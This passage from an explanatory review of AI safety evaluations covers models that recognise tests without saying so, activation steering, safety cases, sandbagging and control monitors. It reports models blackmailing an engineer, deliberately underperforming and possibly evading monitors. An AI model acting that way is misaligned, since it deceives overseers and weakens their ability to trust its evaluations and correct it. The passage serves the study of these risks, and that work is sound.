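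That team knew what to look for because it had introduced the behaviour itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) deliberately uses the same advantage. Its model leaves a marker whenever it recognises an evaluation, so researchers can check whether a detection method finds cases that the model never mentions. A method that succeeds on a deliberately trained model may still miss a tendency that arose in ordinary training, much as artificial flaws can mislead engineers who set up a production screen.

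Altering activations can also create failures. When Heidari and colleagues altered the internal signal more strongly, some models broke down, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at certain settings. Other researchers have found that the size and even the direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour vary between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so and how it then acts, since a method that suppresses the statement might leave the other two unchanged. These techniques require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often do not have. Activations are also harder to interpret than a corroded joint, because chemists understand corrosion and nobody yet has a comparable account of why a model blackmails an engineer.

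### Can evaluations support a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Li and colleagues say that evaluations provide the main evidence for safety cases across the AI industry. Pan and colleagues think a similar document, which they call a reliability case, is workable if it states the system's function, its conditions of use, what counts as a failure and what changes would make the evidence out of date. In their example, for the self-driving cars in California, they conclude only that the records support continued testing of some companies' cars. For AI agents, they advise starting with tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field.

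Others doubt that evaluations can be relied on this much. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls developers' testing of their own products "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", because companies want to release and so design tests that confirm the product is ready. Independent evaluators would address part of this objection, though they too would face models that recognise tests. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (November 2026) criticises the inference drawn from evaluations. A valid measurement may still be too narrow to support a claim about a whole product, and a failure that an attacker can produce may be serious without showing how common it is. The paper proposes a framework that traces each step from a risk to a decision, but says that whether it improves practice remains to be tested.

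The two sides disagree less once the claim is specific. The claim that evaluations can best support is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If skilled testers with good tools try hard and fail, ordinary users will probably fail too, just as a part that survives far beyond its required load needs little extrapolation. The claim weakens if users later have better tools or more time than the testers, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Summerfield and colleagues note that a prominent study of such underperformance had told or trained its models to do it, so the study is not evidence that models would do it on their own.

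A claim that a capable model will rarely misbehave depends on all five premises, and current evidence supports it only for familiar uses with plenty of past conversations to replay. The claim is weakest for long-running agents with new tools, where misbehaviour could do the most damage.

Developers can rely less on predicting the model's behaviour if they argue that controls would stop any serious harm. Testers can then attack the controls by instructing a model to misbehave, without having to guess how often it would do so unprompted. These tests still cover only the ways around the controls that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's replay tested its monitor on situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and a more capable model may evade the monitor in a way that nobody has seen.
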